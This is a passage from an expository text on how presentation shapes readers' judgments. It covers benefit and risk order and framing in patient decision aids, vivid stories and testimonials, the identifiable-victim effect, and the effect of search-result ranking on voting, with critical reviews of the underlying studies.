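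A large randomized test would fix these weaknesses, but it wouldn't solve the harder problem of telling which wording is biased. It could show that one wording gets 4 points more support than another, but even a control group has to read some version of the question, so there is no result unaffected by wording to compare them with. Taking the midpoint doesn't help, because it depends on which wordings the researchers chose. The midpoint of Gallup's two results on assisted dying is about 60%, but adding a third question that asked whether doctors should be allowed to kill their patients on request would probably have changed the midpoint.

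## Benefits and risks in patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or web page that helps a patient choose between medical options, including doing nothing. It describes the benefits and harms of each option and usually asks the patient which of these matter most to her. As *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* explains, the aid does not advise her to choose one option over another.

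Writing a patient decision aid is much like writing a two-sided text on assisted dying. The right answer depends partly on the reader's values, both sides have serious considerations, and one side has to be presented first. The main difference is that a decision aid presents mostly numbers, which are easier to state fairly than moral arguments.

*Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, cites the 2017 Cochrane review of decision aids, which covered 105 studies with 31,043 people. The review found that the aids improve patients' knowledge and help them feel clearer about their values. But a patient who learns every fact in an aid can still lean one way because of how the aid presented those facts.

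### The tamoxifen trial

The drug tamoxifen can halve the risk of a first breast cancer in women at high risk. It can also cause blood clots, cancer of the womb lining and menopause-like symptoms. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 high-risk women an online decision aid about the drug and varied how it presented the facts.

*Women's decisions regarding tamoxifen for breast cancer prevention* (2010) describes the design and the overall results for the same women. The aid varied five features:

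- whether the risks or the benefits of tamoxifen came first
- whether it included the women's chances of colon cancer, a heart attack and death from any cause
- whether it showed the numbers in pictures or in tables
- whether it stressed the total risk or the amount that tamoxifen added or removed
- whether it gave risks out of 100 or out of 1,000

Five features with two settings each make 32 possible versions, and the researchers used 16 of them. In a design like this, about half the women get each setting of each feature, so one trial can test all five. Afterwards the women answered questions about what they knew, how worried they were about side effects, how good a choice tamoxifen was for them and whether they were likely to take it.

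Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of tamoxifen than women who learned about the benefits first. This is a recency effect, as in most of the mock trials. A developer who opened with the benefits, perhaps because it seems natural to start with what a drug is for, would have made tamoxifen less attractive.

The order effect disappeared among women who also received the information about other health risks. Ubel and colleagues didn't test whether information about other treatments would also remove the effect.

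Bonner and colleagues describe a possible explanation, which is that people find it hard to judge a single unfamiliar number without a comparison. A woman who learns that her chance of breast cancer over five years is 2.6% may have no idea whether that is high, so she may rely on whichever part of the aid is freshest in her mind. If she also knows her chance of a heart attack, she can compare the two numbers instead.

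The belief-adjustment model explains the recency effect but not why the extra statistics removed it. The model predicts recency for complex tasks, and this task was complex, since the aid and the questions took 49 minutes on average. The extra statistics made the task even longer and more complex, so under this model the effect should have persisted.

The disappearance of the order effect is also harder to establish than the effect itself. To show that the extra information made the difference, researchers must compare the order effect in women who received it with the effect in those who did not. Each of those effects comes from only half the sample, so the margin of error for the comparison is twice as large as for the overall order effect. The women rated how good a choice tamoxifen was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.1. With the 632 women who finished,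 the margin would be about 0.17 points for the order effect and 0.34 for the comparison. Another trial should repeat the result before developers rely on it.

Bonner and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison can itself bias readers by changing how large a risk seems. A 2.6% chance of breast cancer may look hardly worth a daily pill next to a much higher chance of a heart attack, but it would look alarming next to the chance of dying in a plane crash. In one study they review, women told that their risk of breast cancer was above average were more inclined to choose treatment than women told it was below average, although the risk was the same.

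### Survival and mortality

In the best-known test of wording in medicine, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation, 32 die within one year and 66 within five years. For radiation the figures are 0, 23 and 78. Surgery therefore leads to more deaths within one year but fewer within five.

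Some participants read these figures for deaths, and others read the matching figures for survival, such as 90 of 100 people living through surgery. In the results that Tversky and Kahneman later quoted, 18% of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the death figures. Tversky and Kahneman thought cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seemed to participants a bigger advantage than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected doctors no less than patients.

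One objection to the disease problem is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. This objection applies less to decision aids, because a reader told that 90 of 100 people survive an operation can subtract to find that 10 do not.

The effect is usually smaller. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, *Framing of health information messages*, covered 35 studies. On average, describing the same fact positively or negatively made almost no difference to how persuasive people found it, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. McNeil's participants may have been unusually sensitive to wording because one option carried no risk of immediate death, which stands out much more in a list of deaths than in a list of survivors.

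The usual remedy is to give both figures with the same denominator and time period. The table does this for a drug like tamoxifen. The cancer figures combine the average risk in the trial with the claim that the drug halves it, and the blood clot figures are invented.

| Out of 1,000 women over five years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Get breast cancer | 26 | 13 |
| Do not get breast cancer | 974 | 987 |
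| Have a serious blood clot | 5 | 10 |
| Do not have a serious blood clot | 995 | 990 |

A writer who wanted to promote the drug could say that it halves the risk of breast cancer, and that 990 of every 1,000 women who take it have no serious clot. A writer who wanted to discourage its use could say that it doubles the risk of a clot, and that 974 of every 1,000 women avoid breast cancer without it. All four claims are true, and each writer mentions one benefit and one harm. Each slants the comparison by giving one outcome as a relative change in risk and the other as an absolute number of women unaffected. A reader who has the whole table can see that the drug prevents 13 cancers and causes 5 clots per 1,000 women, though she still has to decide how bad a clot is compared with a cancer.

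The common denominator matters because people can compare 26 in 1,000 with 13 in 1,000 more easily than "1 in 38" with "1 in 77". Bonner and colleagues recommend avoiding the "1 in" format because it makes risks seem slightly but consistently larger. They also recommend saying who the number is about. A patient told that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems might think she will have trouble 30% of the times she has sex, when the figure means that 30–50% of patients have problems.

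Existing aids don't always meet these requirements. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* rates five aids from 1 to 4 on a list of quality criteria. Two got the lowest score on whether they let patients compare outcomes over the same period, and one got the lowest score on whether it used the same denominator.

Giving every figure both ways doubles the number of figures, and people who are less comfortable with numbers already struggle to find and compare the ones they need. The writer must also still choose whether each pair of rows starts with the women who fall ill or those who stay well.

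### What the standards mean by balance

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are the main international criteria for judging decision aids. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) report in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that the latest version, 5.0, came from a vote by 202 patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers from 26 countries. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) published the full account, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, in the *BMJ* in June 2026.

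The standards separate criteria that are essential for reducing the risk of harmful bias from those that are only desirable. Showing the positive and negative features of the options in a balanced manner is essential, but the specific ways of doing it are all in the desirable group:

- side-by-side comparison of benefits and harms
- both survival and death rates
- a common denominator
- the same time frame for all options
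- the chances of other diseases or of dying from any cause

The last of these is the kind of information that removed the order effect in the tamoxifen trial. None of the criteria covers whether benefits or harms should come first.

An aid could therefore meet the essential requirement while giving only survival rates, if the assessor judged the result neutral. Much then depends on how balance is defined. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles for the IPDAS group and found that only 12 defined the term. Their definition requires an aid to be complete and unbiased in content and format, so that people can process the information without bias. This applies to the list of options too, so an aid that compares two screening tests but omits the option of no test is incomplete, however fairly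 it treats the two.

Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021) updated the review in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*. Their definition adds that the information should be salient and should let people focus on its important elements, in a way that "does not favor one option over another". This is useful because an aid can list a rare but serious harm at the bottom, where readers may miss it. But it also makes balance harder, since drawing attention to one element draws it away from the others.

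Of the 64 articles that Martin and colleagues included, 42 measured how balanced an aid was, but only 8 examined what might introduce bias. Martin and colleagues suggest that developers run experiments to test new components of an aid for cognitive bias, as Ubel and colleagues did for order.

Not everyone agrees that an aid should always be neutral. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an argument that if patients already have a known bias, an aid may lean the other way to give them a balanced view overall. Others reply that an aid can correct misconceptions in a separate section, and that a text meant to increase the use of a treatment should be called something else, such as a "health promotion tool".

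The tamoxifen trial shows how risky it is to guess at readers' bias. Earlier research had found that women often overestimate the drug's side effects, so a developer might have put the risks first to offset this. But after reading the aid, 63% of the women in the trial answered at least five of six factual questions correctly, and 60% still thought that tamoxifen was not a good choice for them. The women who answered all six questions wrongly made up 3% of the sample but 9% of those who said they were likely to take the drug. Ignorance evidently did not explain most of the reluctance, so a nudge towards the drug would have worked against a preference that many informed women held.

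### Side-by-side display

Side-by-side display has the most support of any layout in these reviews. It is usually a table with a column for each option and a row for each consequence. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that had asked at least ten people whether a decision aid was balanced. In the six studies of aids with a side-by-side display, 70% to 96% of people rated the aid as completely balanced, compared with 16% to 57% in the other four.

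The comparison is weaker than the gap between the two ranges suggests. The aids dealt with different decisions, from back pain to prenatal testing, and nobody had randomly assigned people to a layout. In two of the four studies with low ratings, including the one at 16%, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the aid had a side-by-side display. Two of the six studies with high ratings had fewer than 20 participants, and one of the reviewers had co-written the two studies with the highest ratings.

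All ten studies also measured whether people thought the aid was balanced, which is different from whether it was. Each woman in the tamoxifen trial saw only one order, so she could sincerely call it fair whichever one it was. People may also overlook a slant they agree with. One desirable criterion in IPDAS 5.0 is evidence that undecided patients found the aid balanced, which partly addresses this second problem.

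A table may reduce order effects because it breaks up the two long blocks of benefits and harms, so a reader can take in a benefit and a harm of the same option within a few seconds and go back to either. In Engel's study of mock jurors, mixing the incriminating and exculpating evidence gave conviction rates between those for the two orders that presented all of one side first. But a table still puts one column and one row first, and Abhyankar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the display helps people process information without bias. A trial could test this by swapping the columns for half the readers and comparing the effect with that of the same swap in ordinary paragraphs.

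### Perceptions, intentions and choices

Ubel and colleagues found that the order of benefits and risks changed what women thought of tamoxifen. This effect may hardly matter if the women would have made the same choice whatever the order. The trial's overall results give some support to that possibility, because few of the women acted on what they had read.

| | Said just after reading that they were likely to | Had done so three months later |
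|---|---|---|
| Look for more information | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Talk to a doctor about tamoxifen | 29.5% | 5.8% |
| Take tamoxifen | 5.8% | 0.9% |

The women were asked about taking the drug in the next year, but the follow-up came after three months, so the last row is not a fair test of whether they kept to their intentions. The 0.9% is three women, too few for the trial to have detected an effect of order on actual choices, so the result doesn't rule one out. Even for intentions, with about 316 women in each order, a difference of less than about 3.6 percentage points could easily have been chance.

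The effect of a small change in perception on choices depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. Suppose that women rate tamoxifen from 1 to 5 and intend to take it if their rating is above 4. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the trial's average of 2.2 and standard deviation of 1.1, about 5% intend to take it. An order effect that raises every rating by 0.2 increases this to about 7.5%. If the average were 4 instead, the same effect would increase the share from 50% to about 57%. Tamoxifen was so unpopular that order could change few decisions, but it could change more for a treatment that divides patients evenly.

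The Cochrane review of framing also supports the sceptic, since it concluded that wording has little if any consistent effect on what people do about their health. Amsalem and Zoizner found the same gap between attitudes and behaviour for political frames. A patient has time to change her mind between reading an aid and starting a treatment, and she usually has to talk to a doctor first. Someone who reads about assisted dying may never face a decision of her own. In that case the outcome that matters is her opinion, and no doctor will discuss it with her.

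Trials that follow patients up to their decisions can also miss an order effect because of how they define success. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* describes a trial of 585 women, some of whom received a decision aid about tamoxifen and a similar drug. The researchers counted a decision as informed if the woman knew enough and her decision matched her attitude to the drugs. This is a sensible way to test whether an aid helps, but if the order of the benefits and risks changes a woman's attitude and she acts on it, her decision still matches her attitude and is counted as informed.

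## Vivid examples in balanced texts

A news article or decision aid can give fair figures for both sides and then tell one patient's story. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on whether vivid information has more influence on judgment, and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Many people assume that readers will follow the story, as the psychologists Nisbett and Ross predicted in 1980. They argued that vivid information attracts more attention and comes to mind more easily.

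Taylor and Thompson found better evidence for the effects of salience than for those of vividness, and they attributed the difference to competition for attention. An item can be salient only in relation to other material. In a typical vividness experiment, one group reads all of a vivid message and another reads all of a plain version, so nothing competes with the vivid message for attention.

This makes the weak results less reassuring for two-sided texts. If a text gives the opponents of assisted dying a story about a widow and the supporters only general claims, the two sides compete for the reader's attention.

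In 1980, Reyes, Thompson and Bower had mock jurors read the evidence from both sides of a drink-driving trial. They made one side's evidence more vivid, which did not affect the verdicts jurors gave straight away but did affect their judgments two days later. An experiment that measures opinions only straight after reading could therefore miss the effect.

### How large the average effect is

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. The experiments compared a vivid message with a plain one, usually in an advertisement or a health campaign. The vivid versions used photographs, concrete words or personal stories. The table gives the average advantage of the vivid version in standard deviations, with the 95% range in brackets.

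| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes | Effect on intentions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.43) | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56) |
| Without small samples | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Without outliers | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |

If opinions on a question follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.31 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to about 62%, and a shift of 0.17 would raise it to about 57%.

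Even the smaller figure may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the numbers, so some null results never entered the average. Their plots also showed the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies get published mainly if they find large effects. A statistical test for this pattern fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a test on so few studies could miss real bias.

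Effects on attitudes also varied widely around the average, from −0.46 to 1.82. Stories seemed to affect intentions more than other kinds of vividness did, but this is based on only five experiments, one of which had an effect of 2.22. Only three of the 43 experiments directly compared a story or anecdote with statistics. Two found almost no difference in attitudes (−0.08 and 0.12), and the third had the 2.22 effect on intentions. Together they give little support to the popular belief that stories persuade people more than statistics do.

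### When vividness helps a message and when it distracts

Frey and Eagly (1993) found that people agreed less with a recorded editorial when its language was concrete than when it was abstract. They proposed that the colourful details distracted listeners from the argument.

Later researchers suggested that vivid details help an argument if they illustrate its main point and hurt it if they illustrate something else. The widow who hides her worry about care-home fees illustrates the opponents' claim that doctors can't always detect pressure. If the writer described her garden and cat instead, readers might remember those details but not the claim.

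Blondé and Girandola found no support for this suggestion, though it is plausible. The effect on attitudes was only 0.09 standard deviations larger for vivid details that fitted the argument than for those that did not. The range around that estimate runs from −0.21 to 0.39, so the real difference could be larger than the average effect of vividness.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, offer another explanation, arguing that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the information available to the reader is, including what she already remembers. The widow's story might remind one reader of a relative who felt pushed into a care home, and another of a relative who spent months in pain and wanted to die. The second reader could become more sympathetic to assisted dying, even though the story was meant to illustrate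 the case against it. In the meta-analysis, vividness improved attitudes more in experiments where people had more positive thoughts about the message, but only six experiments had measured those thoughts.

Writers are also likely to overestimate how much vivid examples sway readers. In experiments that Taylor, Thompson and their colleagues published in 1988, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their attitudes more. An editor who feels that a story sways readers toward one side may be right, but that feeling is weak evidence. Readers' complaints about a story are weak evidence for the same reason, as are focus groups' complaints about a referendum question.

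### Individual cases in news reports

News reports often combine a general fact, such as the share of patients who recover, with individual cases. Researchers call the general fact base-rate information and the cases exemplars. *Effects of popular exemplars in television news*, by Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave, notes that base-rate information is usually systematic and representative. Exemplars need not be, and *Exemplification Effects* (2020) reports that scholars have criticised journalists for choosing them very selectively.

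Dolf Zillmann, Hans-Bernd Brosius and their colleagues tested what happens when the cases in a report don't match its figures, varying the mix of cases while keeping the topic the same. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) used eight versions of a magazine article about carjacking. The cases distorted the facts minimally, mildly, substantially or extremely, and each level of distortion was paired with either precise or imprecise base rates. This design can show whether precise figures protect readers from unrepresentative cases. In general, this line of research has found that readers' impressions of how common something is follow the cases more closely than the stated figures.

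Suppose an article says that 750 of 1,000 patients recovered after an operation, and then describes one more patient who recovered and one who did not. The two added cases should hardly change a careful reader's estimate of the recovery rate. Even if they were a random sample, including them would lower the rate only from 75% to 74.95% (751 of 1,002). If the journalist picked them for their stories, they provide no evidence about the rate.

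A meta-analysis of 26 comparisons with 5,480 people found that messages with exemplars (individual cases) were more persuasive on average than messages with base rates or without exemplars. This finding concerns exemplars in general, not specifically texts in which the cases and the figures conflict.

Choosing representative cases is a remedy only when the outcomes are common. A writer can represent a 75% success rate with three successes and one failure. But if an outcome affects one person in 100, a proportionate set would need 99 cases without it for every case with it. An article with four cases must either omit the outcome or make it look at least 25 times as common as it is.

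### Patient testimonials

Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron tested proportionate cases in 2001, in two studies of prospective jurors in Philadelphia. Participants imagined they had angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) and chose between two treatments. Bypass surgery helped 75% of patients, and balloon angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery without major surgery, helped 50%. Most participants also read short testimonials from hypothetical patients.

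| Study | Bypass testimonials | Angioplasty testimonials | Chose bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3 successes, 1 failure | 1 success, 1 failure | 44% |
| Study 1 | 1 success, 1 failure | 1 success, 1 failure | 30% |
| Study 2 | 3 successes, 1 failure | 2 successes, 2 failures | 37% |
| Study 2 | 2 successes, 2 failures | 2 successes, 2 failures | 34% |
| Study 2 | None | None | 58% |

In Study 1, participants were 14 percentage points more likely to choose bypass when the testimonials matched the statistics. But that version also had four testimonials about bypass instead of two, so the number of testimonials may have contributed to the difference. Study 2 gave both groups the same number of testimonials, and the difference shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

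The last row is more surprising. Even when the mix of testimonials matched the statistics, the share of people choosing bypass was 21 points lower than when they saw statistics alone. One possible reason is that a story about a failed major operation is more discouraging than one about a failed minor procedure, even if the failures appear in the right proportion. We can't say that 58% was the correct result, since a sensible patient might accept a lower chance of success to avoid major surgery.

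Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tried to strengthen the effect of the statistics instead. When participants read the cure rates in ordinary prose, 41% chose bypass if the anecdotes were representative and 20% if they were not. Other participants also saw a pictograph, a picture that shows a rate as a number of figures out of 100, and took a quiz about the rates. In this group, 38% chose bypass with representative anecdotes and 44% with unrepresentative ones, a difference that was not significant.

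A further study tested the quiz and the pictograph separately. The quiz made no difference, but the share choosing bypass rose from 27% without a pictograph to 40% with one. Ubel reports in his slides, *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, that the pictograph didn't improve people's answers to questions about the statistics, and he suggests that it changed how the risks felt. If so, the pictograph worked by making the statistics vivid too, which fits Taylor and Thompson's emphasis on competition for attention.

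Later research suggests that agreement between stories matters. In a survey experiment, 1,616 middle-aged and older Americans decided whether to recommend surgery for hypothetical patients. Two testimonials favoring the same choice strongly affected their recommendations, but a single testimonial had no significant effect. A single widow's story in a text on assisted dying may therefore sway readers less than its prominence suggests.

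Stories can also change how much of the other material people read. In an experiment with a breast cancer decision aid, people who saw patient stories on video spent longer looking for information than those who saw a video without stories. When the aid was in text, people who read stories spent less time than those who read it without them. These changes could help or hurt either side, depending on what readers look at or skip.

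*Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective*, a 2021 review for the group that sets standards for decision aids, reports that there is no agreed best practice for choosing or presenting patients' stories. Stories may help patients engage with an aid and learn from it, but can also lead them to neglect the data.

### One victim or many

Charities often show donors one child instead of a statistic about millions. The idea that people give more to a specific person is called the identifiable-victim effect. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on this effect. People gave considerably more after reading about Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, than after reading how many people needed help. They gave less to Rokia when the appeal also included the statistics. This last result matters most for balanced texts, because it suggests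 that readers don't simply add the effect of a story to the effect of a number.

Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that a picture and personal details increased donations for a single victim but made essentially no difference for a group of eight.

Large replications have failed to find either effect. In Maier and colleagues' 2024 replication of the Rokia study, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*. That limit corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no advantage for a single identified victim.

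These failures fit the earlier evidence. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis put the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping at only 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variation and is just within the limit from the Rokia replication. A name and a photograph may have a very small effect, but it would be far smaller than the original experiments suggested.

Donations to one cause are also a poor model for a choice between two. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, came closer by asking some participants to compare two medical projects that cost the same. One could treat one identified patient, and the other three unidentified patients. Across his experiments on children's cancer and COVID-19, people did not prefer the project that treated the identified patient.

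Side-by-side comparison may also lead readers to give numbers more weight relative to stories. Erlandsson describes an experiment in which people who saw only one of two dictionaries valued a pristine one with 5,000 entries above one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the larger dictionary, since they could tell that 5,000 was comparatively few. Similarly, a vivid case may sway readers less when a two-sided text gives comparable figures for both sides than when it gives a single figure.

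The effect can reverse in politics. In some studies of policy opinions, rather than donations, stories about individuals produced less support for helping people in need than statistics about the problem did. A reader may respond to one person's misfortune by asking what that person could have done differently, but respond to a statistic by thinking about the policy.

### A named person on one side

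In the following short text on assisted dying, only the opponents' case includes a named person. All the people in these examples are invented.

> Supporters argue that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose when to die, and that safeguards can protect patients under pressure. Opponents argue that safeguards will miss some of these patients. Ruth, an 81-year-old widow with terminal cancer, asked her doctor for help to die, then begged him not to tell her son that they had discussed the care-home fees.

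Ruth's story supports the opponents' argument directly, so it is unlikely to distract from it. Nothing on the supporters' side competes with her for attention. One repair is to add a case for the supporters:

> Supporters argue that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose when to die, and that safeguards can protect patients under pressure. Alan, a retired bus driver with motor neurone disease, asked for help to die while he could still speak, then lived eleven more weeks unable to speak. Opponents argue that safeguards will miss some of these patients. Ruth, an 81-year-old widow with terminal cancer, asked her doctor for help to die, then begged him not to tell her son that they had discussed the care-home fees.

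Both sides now have someone readers can picture, but the text is much longer. It also gives the impression that patients like Alan and patients like Ruth are about equally common, which the writer may have no evidence for. To match the real ratio, the writer would need to know how often each situation occurs, and patients who feel pressured have reasons to hide it. The writer must also judge whether Alan's last eleven weeks are as moving as Ruth's plea to her doctor. If they aren't, the text still favors one side. Even if the stories are carefully matched, the angina studies give reason to doubt that readers' opinions would be the same as they would have been without any stories.

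On some questions, one side has no identifiable person to use as an example. A news report can feature a child who had a rare bad reaction to a vaccine, but nobody can identify the children who would have caught the disease without the vaccine. Requiring a case on each side would then favour the side whose victims journalists can find.

The other repair is to remove Ruth and state what her story illustrates:

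> Supporters argue that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose when to die, and that safeguards can protect patients who are under pressure. Opponents argue that safeguards will miss some of these patients, because a patient who worries about being a burden may hide this from her doctor.

This version is shorter and keeps the opponents' reasoning. If Ruth were real, though, it would leave out evidence that such cases happen, and a reader who has never met anyone like her might not understand how a patient could hide the pressure she feels. Removing the story also takes material from only the opponents' side, and they could fairly object if their best evidence is particular cases while the supporters' argument rests on a general principle.

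The choice between the story and the plain sentence should depend on what the story adds. If readers already accept that some patients hide their worries, the plain sentence works almost as well. If they doubt it, the writer should keep a real case and say how common such cases are or that nobody knows. When reliable figures exist, a pictograph may help readers give them due weight despite the story. However, participants in the angina studies didn't have to weigh a moral principle against a patient's story, and a pictograph can't show a principle.

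## Ranked search results on debated questions

A search engine can list pages from both sides of a debate and still rank nearly all of one side's pages above the other's. Readers then have to scroll down or click through to another page of results to reach the other side, and most don't go far. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite figures from February 2017 in which the top three results received 62.3% of clicks and the first page received 88.6%. Ranking therefore affects which pages people read as well as the order in which they read them.

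### Thirty web pages in three orders

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on search rankings and voting in a paper that Epstein (2023) later attached to his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In the first four, Americans considered an old Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates, chose whom they would vote for, researched both on a mock search engine, and then chose again.

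All participants could open the same 30 web pages, listed over five pages of results. For one group, the list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard and ended with those most favourable to Abbott. Another group got the reverse order, and a control group got a list that alternated between the candidates. In most of these experiments, the researchers also moved one page favouring the other candidate into third or fourth place to make the bias harder to notice.

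The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with voters who had not yet cast their ballots. Each list favoured one of the three main candidates, and there was no control group. The table combines all groups whose list favoured a candidate.

| Experiment | People with a biased list | Backed the favoured candidate before searching | Backed the favoured candidate afterwards | Gain in percentage points | "Vote manipulation power" |
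|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one US city | 68 | 31 | 46 | 22.1 | 48.4% |
| 2, one US city | 68 | 30 | 49 | 27.9 | 63.3% |
| 3, one US city | 68 | 30 | 41 | 16.2 | 36.7% |
| 4, US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 18.6 | 37.1% |
| 5, India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 3.6 | 10.6% |

Few participants seemed to notice the bias. In the first experiment, 75% showed no awareness of it, and in India 99.5% showed none. These figures probably overstate how many people missed it, because the researchers counted participants as aware only if they said something had bothered them and then described the bias in their own words.

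### What "vote manipulation power" measures

The last column of the table gives the measure that Epstein and Robertson used for their main results. Let x be the number of people who backed the candidate their list favoured before searching, and x′ the number who did so afterwards. Then:

vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x

In the fourth experiment this is 260/701, or 37.1%. But the 701 people were about half of the 1,400 who saw a biased list, so the gain across the whole group is 260/1,400, or 18.6 percentage points.

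With two candidates, the measure is always about twice the gain in percentage points, because about half the participants start out backing the candidate their list favours. If 45% of the public prefers Gillard, for example, that share is about 45% in the group shown the list favouring her and 55% in the group shown the list favouring Abbott, which averages to 50%. With three candidates the average is a third, so the measure is about three times the gain.

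In the fourth experiment, 69.9% voted for Gillard when her pages came first and 32.6% when they came last, a gap of 37.3 points. The 37.1% figure therefore fairly describes the gap between two opposite rankings, but it is twice the share of voters that a single biased ranking would sway.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig makes a similar criticism in *Watching the watchers*. Epstein and Robertson described their measure as the proportion of undecided voters whom a search engine could sway, and used it to estimate the largest winning margin it could control. Zweig objects that adding together the shifts towards each candidate makes no sense, because nobody would manipulate results in favour of both at once.

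Zweig is right about the description, but the calculation of the margin is correct when two candidates are evenly matched. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other, so a gain of 18.6 points creates a lead of about 37. This reasoning fails with three candidates, and Zweig constructs an example in which the measure reaches 110%.

Zweig also points out that in the fourth experiment the list favouring Gillard persuaded 25% of its group, while the list favouring Abbott persuaded only 13%. The control group's shift of about 6 points towards Gillard explains most of this difference, so the pages may have made a better case for her. Relative to the control group, the two biased lists shifted votes by about 18 and 19 points.

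Zweig puts the shift in India at 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Participants there rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, while the Americans judging Australian politicians rated theirs at about 2. Candidate order on ballots also tends to have its largest effect when voters know little.

Press reports often cite a larger figure from this research, that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more". In the India study, Epstein and Robertson excluded 56 participants who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which raised the result from 10.6% to 19.8%. They argued that a search engine could avoid showing biased rankings to people who would react against them. However, the researchers identified these people by how they had reacted, which a search engine could not know in advance.

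The other number, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment. The margin of error implies that x was only about 20 people in this group. The researchers also compared many overlapping groups, so a few extreme figures would be likely even if all the groups were equally easy to influence.

### Order or exposure

These experiments show that ranking can change votes, but they don't show why. A participant who opened only the top five pages of the list favouring Gillard read almost nothing in favour of Abbott, and might have formed the same opinion after reading those five pages in any other order. That would be an exposure effect, like the one that occurs when voters stop at the first acceptable name on a ballot.

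In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by showing differently ranked search results to people with neutral or weak opinions on debated topics. Wang and Liu (2024) report in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* that the study found no difference in attitude change between the rankings, but that its results suggested exposure might matter.

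The evidence for an effect of exposure is harder to interpret than the null result for ranking, because people chose which results to open. Someone who was already starting to favor school uniforms might open more pages that defend them. Her final opinion would then match what she read even if the pages had not persuaded her.

The distinction matters for any long text that readers abandon early. Suppose an article on assisted dying gives all the supporters' arguments before the opponents', 40% of readers stop halfway, and 70% of those agree with the side they read. Suppose also that readers who finish split evenly, whichever side came first.

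| | Supporters first | Opponents first |
|---|---|---|
| Support among the 40% who stop halfway | 70% | 30% |
| Support among the 60% who finish | 50% | 50% |
| Support among all readers | 58% | 42% |

The two versions of the article differ by 16 points, although the order did not sway anyone who finished. If only 10% of readers stopped halfway, the gap would shrink to 4 points. A writer could therefore reduce the gap by shortening the article or putting each side's main argument near the top. If the order also swayed people who read everything, getting more people to finish would not help.

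### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein and colleagues tested ways to reduce the effect of biased rankings in a study of 3,600 people, using search results about the 2015 British election, in which David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. The list again had 30 pages, 15 for each candidate, and participants had up to 15 minutes to search. Some saw a banner warning that the ranking favoured a named candidate. Others saw the banner and a label beside each result showing whom it favoured.

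| What people with a biased list saw | "Vote manipulation power" | Approximate gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 20 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11 |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 7 |

The labels made people read further down the list. The first page favoring the other candidate was in sixteenth place, and people who could see this from the labels were much more likely to click on it and spend time there. Deeper searching was also associated with smaller shifts, which fits the exposure explanation.

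The banner may have worked without changing what people read, though. People who saw only the banner showed no clear change in which results they opened or how long they read them, yet the ranking's effect fell by almost half. They may have discounted the pages they read once they knew why those pages were at the top. More people moved away from the favoured candidate when results were labelled than when there was no warning, so some may have been reacting against the attempt to influence them.

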